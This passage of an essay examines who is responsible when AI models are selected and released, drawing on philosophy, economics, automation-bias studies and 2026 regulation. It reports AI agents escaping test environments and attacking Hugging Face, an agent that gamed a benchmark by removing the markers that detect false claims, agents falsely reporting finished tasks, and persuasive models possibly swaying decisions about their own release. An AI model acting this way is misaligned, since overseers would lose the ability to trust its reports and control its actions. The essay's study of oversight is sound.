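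In California, a different company, OpenAI OpCo LLC, must comply. The state's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework, issue a report on each new frontier model and notify the state of critical safety incidents. They must also give staff who work on these risks an anonymous internal channel for reporting serious dangers, and pass those reports to their officers and directors at least once a quarter. This last duty fits the tracing condition best because it passes knowledge from the staff who have it to the people who will answer for the outcome. But a quarter is a long time for a company that releases several models a year.

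The California law targets catastrophic risks, which OpenAI's framework describes as including the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The 15,000 dangerous answers in the hospital example would reach separate patients on separate days, so they would probably fall outside this definition no matter how many people they harmed.

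New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and developers had to begin registering in November 2026 (WXXI News, *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce*, 2026). Registration helps the state find the right company, but it does not ensure that anyone there understands a model.

Executives who learn from an incident report how one model failed can judge its successor better, if the report reaches them before they approve it. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* found that AI companies often took weeks or months to disclose that their agents had broken out of test environments, and in some cases did so only after independent researchers had discovered the incidents. OpenAI published a new disclosure framework in September and promised to lean towards transparency even when unsure how much an incident mattered.

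### Auditors and the White House accord

On 29 September 2026, six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord with President Trump. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

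OpenAI cited the accord in November when it signed agreements with four outside evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's promise to let them see some of the resources its own researchers use, including training data, source code, saved versions of models and discussions with staff. METR will examine the alignment and monitoring of OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

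In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of firms but argues that the arrangement falls short of Sam Altman's pledge in September to give evaluators the same access as employees. Apollo's team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, even when that information supports a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learned from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

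Auditors like these may understand some of a model's traits better than the executives do, but they don't decide on its release. If they report only after the launch, they are like the programmers who know the weapon's limits while someone else deploys it. They would help to meet the tracing condition if they had to brief the person who approves the release before she decides. A public report also makes it harder for an executive to claim later that she couldn't have known.

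A board committee has the opposite weakness. Its members have recognised authority and know that shareholders, courts and journalists may hold them responsible, but most of their knowledge comes from the managers they oversee. Letting the committee question the outside evaluators without managers present would help.

### A lawsuit about an earlier choice

In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the July attack in which its agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI called the attack evidence that AI agents can take "dangerous actions that no human directed", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta's office called it "entirely foreseeable" because, it said, OpenAI had chosen to test models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. Both descriptions could be true,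 as in the drunk driver case, where nobody directs the car while the driver is unconscious but the harm still traces back to an earlier human decision. The decision in dispute was to test models, not to release them, but the same reasoning would apply to a release.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names as defendants the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and "Does 1-100", placeholders for defendants the state may identify later. It names no individual, which is normal in a consumer protection case, and a penalty against the company could change how it behaves. But the company could lose the case without anyone learning which person, if any, was able to foresee the attack.

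The state claims that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped the test environment. If staff ignored the signs, at least one person understood what was happening and failed to act. If they missed them, perhaps nobody understood, and we would have to ask what the people who decided how closely to monitor the agents could have known. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face informed it days later.

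OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit singles out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports that OpenAI has published about the attack. No court has tested the allegations. Pusateri's first point doesn't help the company much on tracing, though, because a widely known danger is easier to foresee.

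### Answering without being at fault

Sometimes everyone involved takes reasonable care and a model still causes harm. Baum and colleagues propose "strict moral answerability" for AI agents. Under this principle, the person who sets an agent's goals and limits owes an account of the harm it does even if she is not at fault, because she had an opportunity to take precautions before the agent started. If we extend this to selection decisions, an executive who approved a medical model after careful testing would not deserve punishment if it injured a patient, but she would still have to explain to the patient why she released it and what she will change.

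This helps patients, who might otherwise hear only that the company had followed its procedures. It also gives executives a reason to ask questions before a launch, since they know they will have to answer them afterwards. But a company could appoint an official to apologise for every failure while others choose the models. Baum and colleagues guard against this by distinguishing a role that a person actually carries out from one that exists only on paper. By their reasoning, an official with no say in the release would not be the right person to answer for it, because she had no opportunity to take precautions.

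### Reasons of one's own

The tracing condition grew out of Fischer and Ravizza's ownership requirement. Victims of brainwashing fail this requirement because the reasons they act on are someone else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that indoctrination, subliminal persuasion, strong nudging and psychological manipulation can also defeat ownership. An executive could therefore read every report, sign the release and accept the blame, and still not own the decision if somebody had manipulated her into it.

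Ordinary persuasion doesn't have this effect. An evaluator who convinces the chief executive to delay a launch by showing her the three dangerous answers gives her a reason she can check and make her own. If he frightened her into it with an invented scandal, he would bypass her judgment. The difference is whether the influence depends on true and relevant considerations, and whether she would still accept it if she knew how it worked.

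AI systems complicate this because the models that people choose among can themselves persuade. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, reports that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. These results make it reasonable to ask whether a persuasive model could influence a decision about its own release or retirement, although they do not concern the choice of AI models, and a good argument for a charity is not manipulation.

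Suppose an executive tries out a candidate model for a month, often discusses the company's plans with it, and comes to think it is ready. She may have learned a good deal about its abilities, but she may also have adopted its favourable description of itself, as people do with a charming job applicant. If a rival had bribed a colleague to manipulate her, her decision would have followed the rival's reasons. But if the model learned in training to say whatever pleases people, and nobody meant it to promote itself, her decision may follow no human's reasons and so fail the tracking condition as well.

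She might still be responsible. If she knew that the model was highly persuasive and relied on her private conversations with it anyway, she is like the driver who drank. She chose to judge the model that way, even though the decision to release it may not have been fully her own. This reasoning is weaker for a manager who had no idea that the model could influence her, and we should then ask whether the evaluators knew and failed to warn her.

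A company could measure the effect by giving 100 employees a factual summary of two candidate models and letting another 100 hear the same facts in a conversation with one of the two. If 40 people in the first group and 65 in the second prefer that model, the difference is probably due to how the model presented its case, apart from some chance variation. Simpler precautions would be to let committee members compare answers without knowing which model wrote them, or to keep voters from discussing the vote with a candidate model. Human review of an AI system's recommendation raises further problems when the system also prepares the papers for the decision.

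Users are harder to protect because no committee controls what they discuss with a model. Their ratings and subscriptions influence which models a company keeps, and some users protested when OpenAI tried to retire GPT-4o. Such a protest may express a considered preference or an attachment caused by the model's flattery, and counting the protesters doesn't show which. Individual users can't be expected to foresee how their attachments will affect the next selection decision. The company can, since it sees the ratings of millions of people and could study how the model obtained them. If it treats the ratings as the users' free choice without studying this, responsibility for relying on them traces back to its managers.

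OpenAI's published policies offer little help with either group. In April 2025 the company moved persuasion out of the *Preparedness Framework* and said it would handle the risk through its rules for model behaviour, its ban on political campaigning with its products and its investigations of misuse. The *Frontier Governance Framework* does include harmful manipulation, which OpenAI defines as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, with examples such as election interference. But OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and thinks monitoring after deployment may address these risks better than testing beforehand. That may be sensible for influence campaigns, which become visible only when someone runs them. By the time such monitoring starts, however, the committee has already chosen a model, and any influence a candidate model had on its members has already affected that choice.

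## If AI systems prepare the choice, is a human sign-off still control?

An AI system can shape a selection decision without manipulating anyone if it prepares the material the committee decides from. It may run the tests, discard most of the candidate models and write the summary that recommends one of the rest. The summary may be accurate and the committee free to refuse, but members who know only what is in the summary have little to base a refusal on. Economists analysed the same situation decades ago, with a human subordinate preparing the choice.

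### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. Shareholders, for example, have limited control over their board. Top executives may dominate the board, and they often approve whatever the company's divisions propose. Likewise, a person with formal authority over model releases has formal control but may lack real control.

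In their model, a superior and a subordinate choose one project from several that look identical until somebody investigates. Some projects would do serious damage, so neither wants to pick blindly. The superior discovers what every project is worth with probability E and otherwise learns nothing. The subordinate does so with probability e. If the superior is informed, she picks her own favourite, whatever he recommends. If only the subordinate is informed, he proposes his favourite and she approves it, because on average it is better for her than doing nothing. If neither is informed, they choose nothing. The probabilities are:

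- she chooses: E
- he chooses: (1 − E) × e
- nobody chooses: (1 − E) × (1 − e)

Suppose, with invented values, that an executive investigates the candidates for release herself one time in five (E = 0.2), while the team below her knows them well nine times in ten (e = 0.9). She signs every release, but she makes the choice 20 per cent of the time. The team makes it 72 per cent of the time, and nobody does in the remaining 8 per cent.

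Outsiders may not notice, because the team often wants what she wants. In the simplest version of the model, α is the probability that she and the team prefer the same project. If α is 0.8, the company releases the model she would have chosen in 0.2 + 0.72 × 0.8 = 77.6 per cent of cases, or 84 per cent of actual releases. An auditor who compared the releases with her declared preferences would find a close match and might conclude that she was in control.

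Now suppose she starts to worry about flattery and changes her mind about which models are best. The team's preferences stay the same, so they match hers only 30 per cent of the time. The company now releases her favourite in 0.2 + 0.72 × 0.3 = 41.6 per cent of cases. The team proposes the same models and she approves them, so her new concern can affect only the 20 per cent of choices she investigates. The other releases had agreed with her reasons without depending on them, and Nozick's conditionals are meant to detect that difference.

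In a human team, somebody has the real authority, and we can ask that person for reasons. If an AI system does the team's work, its proposals come from its training, its instructions and the test scores it uses. Whether any person's reasons determine which models are released then depends on who set the training, instructions and tests, and how closely the system follows them.

An uninformed superior still has some power if her subordinate can prove his claims. Aghion and Tirole call information hard when the other party can verify it at no cost, and soft when it amounts to a suggestion. If the information is hard, the superior can refuse to approve a proposal until the subordinate shows that it is not damaging. A release committee could refuse every candidate unless the AI system supplies tests, which the committee's own staff can rerun, for dangerous medical advice. This would give the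 committee control over the worst outcomes, but hardly any over the choice among acceptable candidates.

### Why a better assistant gets less scrutiny

A superior who knows nothing can expect α × e × B from approving proposals, where B is the value to her of her favourite project. Being informed therefore adds only (1 − αe)B. If B is 100, that is 28 in the example with α = 0.8 and e = 0.9, and about 6 if the subordinate improves to α = 0.95 and e = 0.99. A rational superior with other work to do will then investigate less, and she will miss more of the bad proposals that remain.

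In the model, a superior also checks only cursorily when she supervises many people or must decide urgently. If several superiors share the returns, each is tempted to leave the checking to the others, although a conflict of interest among them can make each want to check for herself. A committee that compares dozens of variants shortly before a launch would be overloaded and hurried. It might check more carefully if one member came from outside the division that wants the launch.

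Aghion and Tirole think some inattention is useful because a superior who rarely interferes encourages her subordinates to show initiative. In their model, the best-run firm therefore always overloads its managers a little. That benefit mostly disappears when the subordinate is software, because overruling a grading program does not discourage it. By their model's logic, a company has less reason to let managers remain ignorant of an AI system's proposals than of its employees' proposals.

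A 2022 field experiment supports the worry about good assistants. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés and randomly varied the quality of the AI recommendations. Recruiters with the better AI assessed the applications less accurately than those with the worse one, who spent more time on each résumé and were less likely to follow its recommendation automatically.

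Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Bastani and Cachon, who argue that reliable AI makes it harder to motivate people to check its work. They think people add the most value by deciding whether to trust an AI system, rather than by checking everything it produces. A company that requires a human in the loop without changing what it pays people for and holds them accountable for may get only the illusion of control.

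### What experiments on human review have found

People who review a machine's advice make an error of commission when they follow wrong advice and an error of omission when they miss a problem the machine did not flag. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) takes this distinction from human factors research. Both are forms of automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as relying too much on automated outputs and discounting information that contradicts them.

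The experiment closest to a selection decision took place at MIT Solve, an American platform that runs competitions for social enterprises. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) asked 72 experts and 156 other screeners to decide which of 48 entries on global health equity should advance to the next round. Some screeners worked alone. Others saw a recommendation from the language model GPT-4 to pass or fail each entry, with or without a written rationale. The model generated these rationales as it would any other plausible text, so they did not reveal how it had reached its recommendation.

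Screeners with AI help were 9 percentage points more likely to fail an entry. On criteria that called for personal judgment, they followed recommendations that came with a rationale 12 points more often than those without one, and experts did so as much as non-experts. A more hopeful finding, from mouse-click records, was that screeners who looked more closely at a recommendation to fail an entry on factual grounds were more likely to override it.

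In a later version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), the same group analysed 3,002 decisions. Screeners with AI were 19 per cent more likely to agree with its recommendations. Both AI groups made better decisions than people working alone, but the rationales made people comply more without improving their decisions. Wright (2026) reports in *AI explanations may do more harm than good* that, in the newest version, bare recommendations improved decisions but recommendations with rationales did not, because the rationales led people to accept wrong rejections and correct fewer of the model's mistakes. A rejection counted as wrong if an independent panel of human experts thought the entry should have advanced.

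Wrong rejections matter a lot in choosing AI models, because most versions are dropped early and nobody learns how they would have behaved in use. Suppose an AI grader rejects a version and adds a fluent paragraph about its discouraging tone. The version may just have been less flattering. These results suggest that many reviewers would let the rejection stand.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated whether a tissue measurement lay above or below a 25 per cent threshold, and then saw an AI system's estimate. In 560 assessments with AI support, they moved to the AI's side of the threshold 67 times. They corrected their own mistake in 29 of these cases and gave up a correct judgment in 38. The 38 cases are about 7 per cent of all the assessments, but that total includes every case in which the AI was right or the expert already agreed with it. Time pressure made these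 errors larger but not more frequent.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses a more informative measure of reliance. Where possible, it counts only the cases in which a person's initial decision differed from the AI's recommendation, and it calculates separately how often people then accepted correct and incorrect advice. By this measure, a reviewer who accepts 60 per cent of both the good and the bad advice is not telling them apart, even though she rejects 40 per cent of the advice she initially disagreed with. A company could calculate both rates for its release committee if it recorded the members' opinions before they saw the AI's recommendation.

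How readily people defer to recommendations varies widely. *BiasLab* (2026) cites a hiring study in which people chose equally across groups on their own, but picked a racially biased AI's favoured candidates up to 90 per cent of the time when they received its recommendations. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, describes judges who followed a risk assessment's recommendations 70 per cent of the time. It also describes a laboratory study in which participants changed their predictions in only 7 per cent of cases, and several studies that found frequent overrides.

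People who often override a machine may still be reviewing it badly. In one sentencing study that the review covers, a defendant's race, age, employment and marital status predicted when judges departed from the algorithm. In another study, some judges outperformed the algorithm's recommendations. In an experiment that a researcher described to MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, fact-checkers sometimes overrode an AI that gave a statement a 95 per cent chance of being true. When the AI was very confident, they did worse than the AI alone. A release committee that frequently rejects an AI system's recommendation has some real authority, but its decisions may follow prejudice or stubbornness instead of the relevant reasons.

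### What improves review

*Trusting the Tool* summarises research which found that people over-rely on AI less when they are asked to decide before seeing its recommendation. Psychologists call techniques like this cognitive forcing functions. Each member of a release committee could read a sample of unlabelled answers from every candidate model and write down a ranking before opening the AI's report.

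Explanations can help if they make an answer easier to check than to work out from scratch. An AI grader might report that a candidate gives a wrong dose in answers 14, 61 and 112, which a doctor could confirm in a few minutes. If the grader reported only that the candidate's clinical reasoning seemed less reliable, the doctor would have to read all the answers to check, and would probably just believe it.

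A company can also collect human and AI judgments separately and combine them afterwards, which *Beyond AI advice* found more accurate than showing people the AI's advice. Suppose a human reviewer and an AI grader each judge correctly 80 per cent of the time whether a candidate model is safe, and their errors are unrelated. If they agree, the company accepts their verdict, and if they disagree, another equally accurate reviewer decides without seeing either opinion. The first two are both right 64 per cent of the time. They disagree 32 per cent of the time, and the extra reviewer is right in 80 per cent of those cases, which adds 25.6 points. The procedure is therefore correct 89.6 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for any of the three alone.

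The gain from human review depends on the reviewer's errors being unrelated to the AI's. A reviewer who reads the AI's opinion first will tend to make the same mistakes. The two will also tend to share errors if they rely on the same misleading honesty test, and reviewing independently would not correct this.

How often a committee overrules an AI system may be a misleading measure of the committee's control. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting overrulings to measure real authority, but they warn that subordinates do not propose projects they expect their superior to reject. Similarly, an AI system that learned from a committee's past decisions might make proposals that fit the committee's old preferences, so overrulings would become rare even if the members paid close attention. If the committee's concerns changed, the proposals would still reflect the old ones until somebody retrained the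 system.

### How the law treats a nominal reviewer

European courts have had to decide whether a signature is enough to make a decision human. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled on a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied unfavourable information about her. SCHUFA disclosed her score to her and outlined how it calculated scores, but kept the weights of the individual factors secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

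The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. It reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in legal protection, because the lender could not explain the score and the agency would not have to. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the Court looked past formal authority to real authority. Europe's data protection authorities had already warned in 2018 guidelines that an organisation cannot escape Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". The guidelines require a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision.

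Article 22 does not cover the release of an AI model, because a release is not a decision about a particular person, but the Court's reasoning still applies in part. If a release committee draws strongly on an AI grader's ranking, the people who chose the grader and wrote its instructions have largely made the selection decision, and they should answer for it along with the committee. But a committee can draw strongly on a ranking without giving up control. A committee that designed the grader around its own reasons, tested it on defective models and knows its weaknesses has better grounds for relying on it than a lender has for relying on a secret formula.

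Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems the Act classes as high-risk to enable human overseers to understand what the system can and cannot do, to disregard or reverse its output, and to stop it. Overseers must also stay aware of automation bias. Article 26, as Baum and colleagues explain, requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary skills and competence. The EU has since postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

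These rules apply to areas such as hiring, credit and policing, so a tool that ranks unreleased chatbots would normally fall outside them. Even where they apply, requiring that people be able to override a system does not ensure that they will do so when it is wrong. The medical experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* were free to keep their own estimates but gave up 38 correct ones.

Aghion and Tirole mention that some legal scholars think directors and parent companies should be more liable for harm if they supervise fewer activities, since they could then have known more about each. By this reasoning, an executive who approves two models a year has a weaker excuse for not understanding them than one who approves forty. But a company should not be able to create this excuse by giving one executive so many approvals that she can't be expected to understand any of them.

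### How much of the work AI now does

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development its model Claude carries out. In the index, Claude was rated as "leading" 26 per cent of the work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic noted that its own models made the ratings, so the measure itself depends on AI systems. The figure may still be right, but any tendency in the models to overrate Claude's role would inflate it.

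*BiasLab* found a similar bias in the language models it tested, which uniformly favoured AI-assisted hiring. It advises organisations not to rely on a model's own assessment when deciding whether to use AI to recruit staff. The same caution is reasonable for a company that asks a model whether to delegate more of its research.

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company said that "people still set our research priorities", and it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Help Net Security reported in September that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention.

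*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) found similar limits in an independent test that gave agents research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results.

None of these figures measures how often AI systems choose which model variants go on to the next stage. But researchers who compare training methods usually make that choice too, so if Claude leads a comparison, someone has to decide whether it may also pick the winner. The 26 per cent figure could be the same whether a researcher studies every comparison or accepts them all without studying them.

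A company that uses an AI system to grade other models during training might add a second one to check the grader. This may not help much, because AI reviewers may be too trusting as well. *Trusting the Tool* examines whether language models that look for security holes in software rely too much on reassuring reports from conventional scanning programs. It also tries the remedies that researchers have tested on people, including making the model commit to an answer first.

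Some research systems already run the whole cycle of variation and selection. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) report that the best agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine, the self-rewriting program from the debate about evolvable AI, solved 50 per cent of the tasks on a coding benchmark, up from 20 per cent. They also used the system to reduce a fault in which agents falsely claimed to have run software tools. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers used to detect false claims. The researchers had set the aim, and they discovered the trick because they could trace the changes in the code, whereas someone who saw only the perfect score would have approved the agent.

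Liu and Xu divide human decision-making power into the power to define an AI system's goals and the final say over crucial choices. AI companies claim to keep both. AI systems do more and more of the work in between, generating candidates, running tests and eliminating most versions. The Darwin Gödel Machine shows how a goal can get lost in this work even though people set it and have the final say.

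Liu and Xu would assign authority by risk. AI could make routine decisions alone, propose moderate-risk decisions under human supervision, and only support people in making high-risk ones. This is sensible for single decisions, but eliminating one weak model variant among hundreds will always look routine, even though the risk may lie in many such eliminations together.

### Writing the reasons down in advance

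Baum and colleagues propose exercising control before an AI agent starts work, to deal with cases like this. They describe a research-group leader whose AI secretary handles dozens of messages an hour. It has a good reason for each meeting it declines, such as a full diary or an unfamiliar sender. Over a week, however, it turns away mostly students, because they tend to ask at short notice. The leader cares about supervising students and would reject this pattern, but she could not have seen it in any single refusal.

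An automated selection procedure could drift in the same way. Suppose half of a company's model versions admit when they are unsure and half do not. In each round, an AI system keeps 45 of every 100 versions that admit uncertainty and 55 of every 100 others, perhaps because confident answers score slightly better. This gap would be hard to notice in one round, but after ten rounds only about 12 per cent of the remaining versions admit uncertainty.

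To prevent this, the responsible person writes what Baum and colleagues call a normative agenda, an explicit statement of the reasons and limits that govern the agent's work. A company could adapt the agenda's four kinds of content to selection as follows.

| Part of the agenda | Possible content for selecting a model for hospitals |
|---|---|
| Purposes | Find a version that is more honest than the current one; if honesty and speed conflict, prefer honesty |
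| Limits of authority | The system may discard versions that fail basic tests; it may not change the tests, delete rejected versions or release anything |
| Considerations | Admitting uncertainty is valuable even if users rate it lower; patients' interests count although they never use the model |
| Conditions for calling a person | Two tests disagree, a version behaves unlike earlier ones, or the share of cautious versions drops by 5 points |

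The responsible person then inspects what the system did and revises the agenda. Baum and colleagues want the agenda to consist of reasons that can outweigh one another and admit exceptions. A closed list of rules would not satisfy them, even if it produced the right results. They also require records that a person can read, because justifications are useless if there are too many to get through. Revisions must take effect soon enough for the next inspection to show whether they worked.

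In the earlier example, the company released the executive's favourite only 41.6 per cent of the time when the team ignored her new concern about flattery. If an AI system replaces the team and she writes that concern into its agenda, it might propose her favourite nine times out of ten. She still investigates only one case in five, but the company then releases her favourite in 0.2 + 0.72 × 0.9 = 84.8 per cent of cases. Most releases now depend on her reasons, although she does no more than before when she signs off. A sign-off can therefore be part of real control if the person who signs has effectively shaped the work that precedes it.

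Software also makes this dependence easier to test. A company can change one consideration in the agenda, rerun the system on the same candidates and see whether the result changes. It can repeat this hundreds of times, which would work less well with a human committee because its members would remember their previous choice. In this respect, an automated procedure with a good agenda could track human reasons better than an executive who decides from a one-page summary.

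Inspection has to include the rejected versions. Suppose the system has discarded 500 versions, ten of them wrongly. An inspector who examines 50 at random has about a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one of the ten. Her chance would be higher if she also examined some versions that the system had narrowly rejected.

The timing of the review also matters. Aghion and Tirole describe an arrangement in which a subordinate can proceed without approval and a superior can stop him afterwards, at a cost. She will step in only if the expected loss is greater than that cost. If withdrawing a released model would cost a company five million dollars, its managers have a financial reason to tolerate any fault they expect to cost less. Inspecting models before release, while the other candidates still exist, keeps the cost of changing course low.

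### Who answers, and the illusion of control

Baum and colleagues' four types of failure, in specification, translation, compliance and inspection, can also be used to assign responsibility. The responsible person must answer for the failure if her agenda left out something her role required or if she never read the results. If she did her part but the system could not turn her agenda into behaviour or did not follow it, the provider who built the system must answer. The provider is also responsible if the records are unreadable. Both parties can be fully responsible for the same harm, because one party's responsibility does not reduce the other's. When a company builds its own grading system, the provider may be another department, so the company would have to name a responsible person in each department.

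Roles also help with Veluwenkamp's worry that if a system responds to reasons that apply to everyone, this does not show who is responsible. Baum and colleagues reply that the reasons in an agenda belong to someone because of her position. Anyone may have reason to care whether a hospital model admits uncertainty, but the head of medical products has a particular duty to protect the hospital's patients, and the agenda expresses that duty. This works only where someone holds such a role. A trait like flattery may not belong to any department, in which case the company would first have to create the role.

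The most serious objection is that this paperwork could produce an illusion of control. Baum and colleagues admit that an organisation can turn agendas and inspection schedules into "oversight theatre", which satisfies regulators without affecting what the system does. They do not claim that their requirements prevent this, but argue that they make the pretence easier to recognise, since an agenda made of reasons looks different from a checklist. They add that the responsible person remains answerable even if she carefully followed the procedure without exercising real oversight.

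Rerunning the selection with a changed agenda is a stronger check, because the result would stay the same if the agenda had no influence on it. But a company could publish only the reruns that worked, so someone outside the team should choose which consideration to change. Inspectors should examine the models as well as the system's account of them. Baum and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers attacked deployed AI agents, and some agents reported finishing tasks that they had not finished.

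Baum and colleagues think that current agent systems do not meet their requirements, and that people should postpone using high-risk systems that cannot be overseen effectively. For model selection, this would mean letting researchers decide which variants to eliminate, or running fewer variants so that people can examine each one. Either would slow development, so a company would be tempted to conclude that its own system was good enough.

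Their account also covers only a single person who supervises one or more agents. They leave aside oversight shared by several people or held by an institution, which is how most selection decisions are overseen. They also concede that employers, funders and regulators limit what the responsible person can write into the agenda. A research lead whose chief executive wants a version that beats a competitor's by March will list that among the agenda's purposes, and a system that follows the agenda faithfully will select for it.

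## Can one company control selection if its rivals would fill the gap?

A research lead who has to beat a competitor by March is responding to another company's plans as well as her own. Customers can usually find a similar model elsewhere, so the effect of one developer changing its model depends partly on what the others offer. A company may select its models for good reasons, in a way that meets the tracking condition, without much changing the AI systems people use.

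### Five developers and one trait

In a hypothetical market, five developers have equal shares, and all of them sell models with a trait T, such as flattery. One developer concludes that T harms users and removes it. If its users stay, T falls from 100 per cent of use to 80 per cent. If 90 per cent of them leave for rivals, the developer keeps only 2 per cent of the market and T falls only to 98 per cent. If all five remove T together, it disappears, because users who miss it have no rival to switch to.

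| Who removes T | What users do | Share of use with T |
|---|---|---|
| One developer | Its users stay | 80% |
| One developer | 90% of its users leave for rivals | 98% |
| One developer | Its users stay, and 10% of each rival's users join it | 72% |
| Four developers | 90% of their users leave for the fifth | 92% |
| All five | Nobody can find a model with T | 0% |

When four developers remove T and the fifth keeps it, the fifth ends up with 92 per cent of the market, so each has a strong incentive to be the one that keeps it. The outcome also depends on the trait. Users may enjoy flattery and notice when it stops, but few would leave because a model no longer gives wrong doses, and a company can't blame its customers' tastes for a defect they don't know about.

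The developer that removes T and loses most of its users meets the tracking condition at the company level, because it changed its model in response to what it learned about T and would have kept T if the evidence had been different. At the population level, the condition depends on whether the mix of models in use would have been different if people's reasons had been different. One developer's change of mind altered that mix by 2 percentage points.

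Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not say how large the system that tracks human reasons must be. Since legislators can be among the people whose reasons count, one could treat a whole market, with its laws, as the system. The right level depends on the claim. To show that a company is responsible for the model it released, it is enough that the company tracks human reasons. But if a government assures the public that humans decide what kind of AI society gets, the mix of models on the market has to respond to human reasons.

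A market can pass this test even if some companies in it fail. Economists have long argued that competition can favour firms that serve buyers well, whatever the firms intend. If buyers disliked T, it might vanish without any manager worrying about it, and a law against T would have the same effect. But all five developers might privately prefer a market without T and still keep T because each fears being the only one to give it up. The mix of models would then fail to track a reason that every selector holds. In July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described AI companies' position this way. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if everyone cooperated.

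### The power to do otherwise

Fischer and Ravizza distinguished guidance control, the basis of the two conditions, from regulative control, which includes the power to do otherwise. They held that moral responsibility requires only guidance control. Their best-known support is a type of case that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt introduced in 1969. Jones is deciding whether to do something Black wants him to do. Without Jones's knowledge, Black can take over his brain, and will do so if Jones is about to decide against it. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, and Black never interferes. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet it seems fair to hold him responsible, because Black had no part in what happened.

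Like Black, rivals are ready to step in, since they would supply T to any user the developer stops supplying. But Black would have made Jones act, whereas rivals cannot make the developer keep T in its own model. The developer therefore has regulative control over its model, though not over the market. Philosophers who reject Frankfurt's conclusion, and think responsibility always requires an alternative, should still hold the developer responsible for its release, because it could have left T out.

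Fischer and Ravizza treated the consequences of actions similarly, looking at how an outcome actually came about and leaving out back-up causes that never operated. On this approach, a developer that sells a flattering model is responsible for the flattery its users receive, even if most of them would have found the same flattery elsewhere. It is not responsible in this way for what the other four developers sell.

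Guidance control is enough to assign responsibility for what has happened, but people who want a different mix of models also need the power to bring it about. In the example, no single developer has that power, but the five have it together as long as no newcomer offers T.

### Is competitive pressure an excuse?

Fischer and Ravizza counted coercive threats among the things that can excuse people. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain that a threatened person may obey even though he recognises strong moral reasons not to. The strength of the excuse depends on the threat. Suppose a lorry driver knows that his brakes are worn. If a gunman in the cab orders him to drive, hardly any reason could make him refuse. If his employer threatens to dismiss him, he may also drive, but he would probably refuse if the brakes had failed completely. So the driver threatened with dismissal is still responding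 to reasons, including his wish to keep his job. He made a choice, though we may blame him less than his employer.

A company that expects to lose 90 per cent of its users is arguably closer to the driver with the gunman. It could no longer pay for its staff and chips, and whoever took it over might restore T within weeks, undoing its managers' choice. Hendrycks's remark about the merely nominal power of managers applies best to such a case.

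But most commercial pressure is weaker, and we can test it by asking what would have stopped the company. If it would have withdrawn the model on learning that T had caused deaths, then it could respond to moral reasons, and it weighed flattery against competition and other reasons and judged it not serious enough to withdraw the model. A company might accept losing 5 per cent of its users to remove T but not 50 per cent, so the forecast matters. Managers who have never tried removing T, even in one country, don't know that they would lose 90 per cent.

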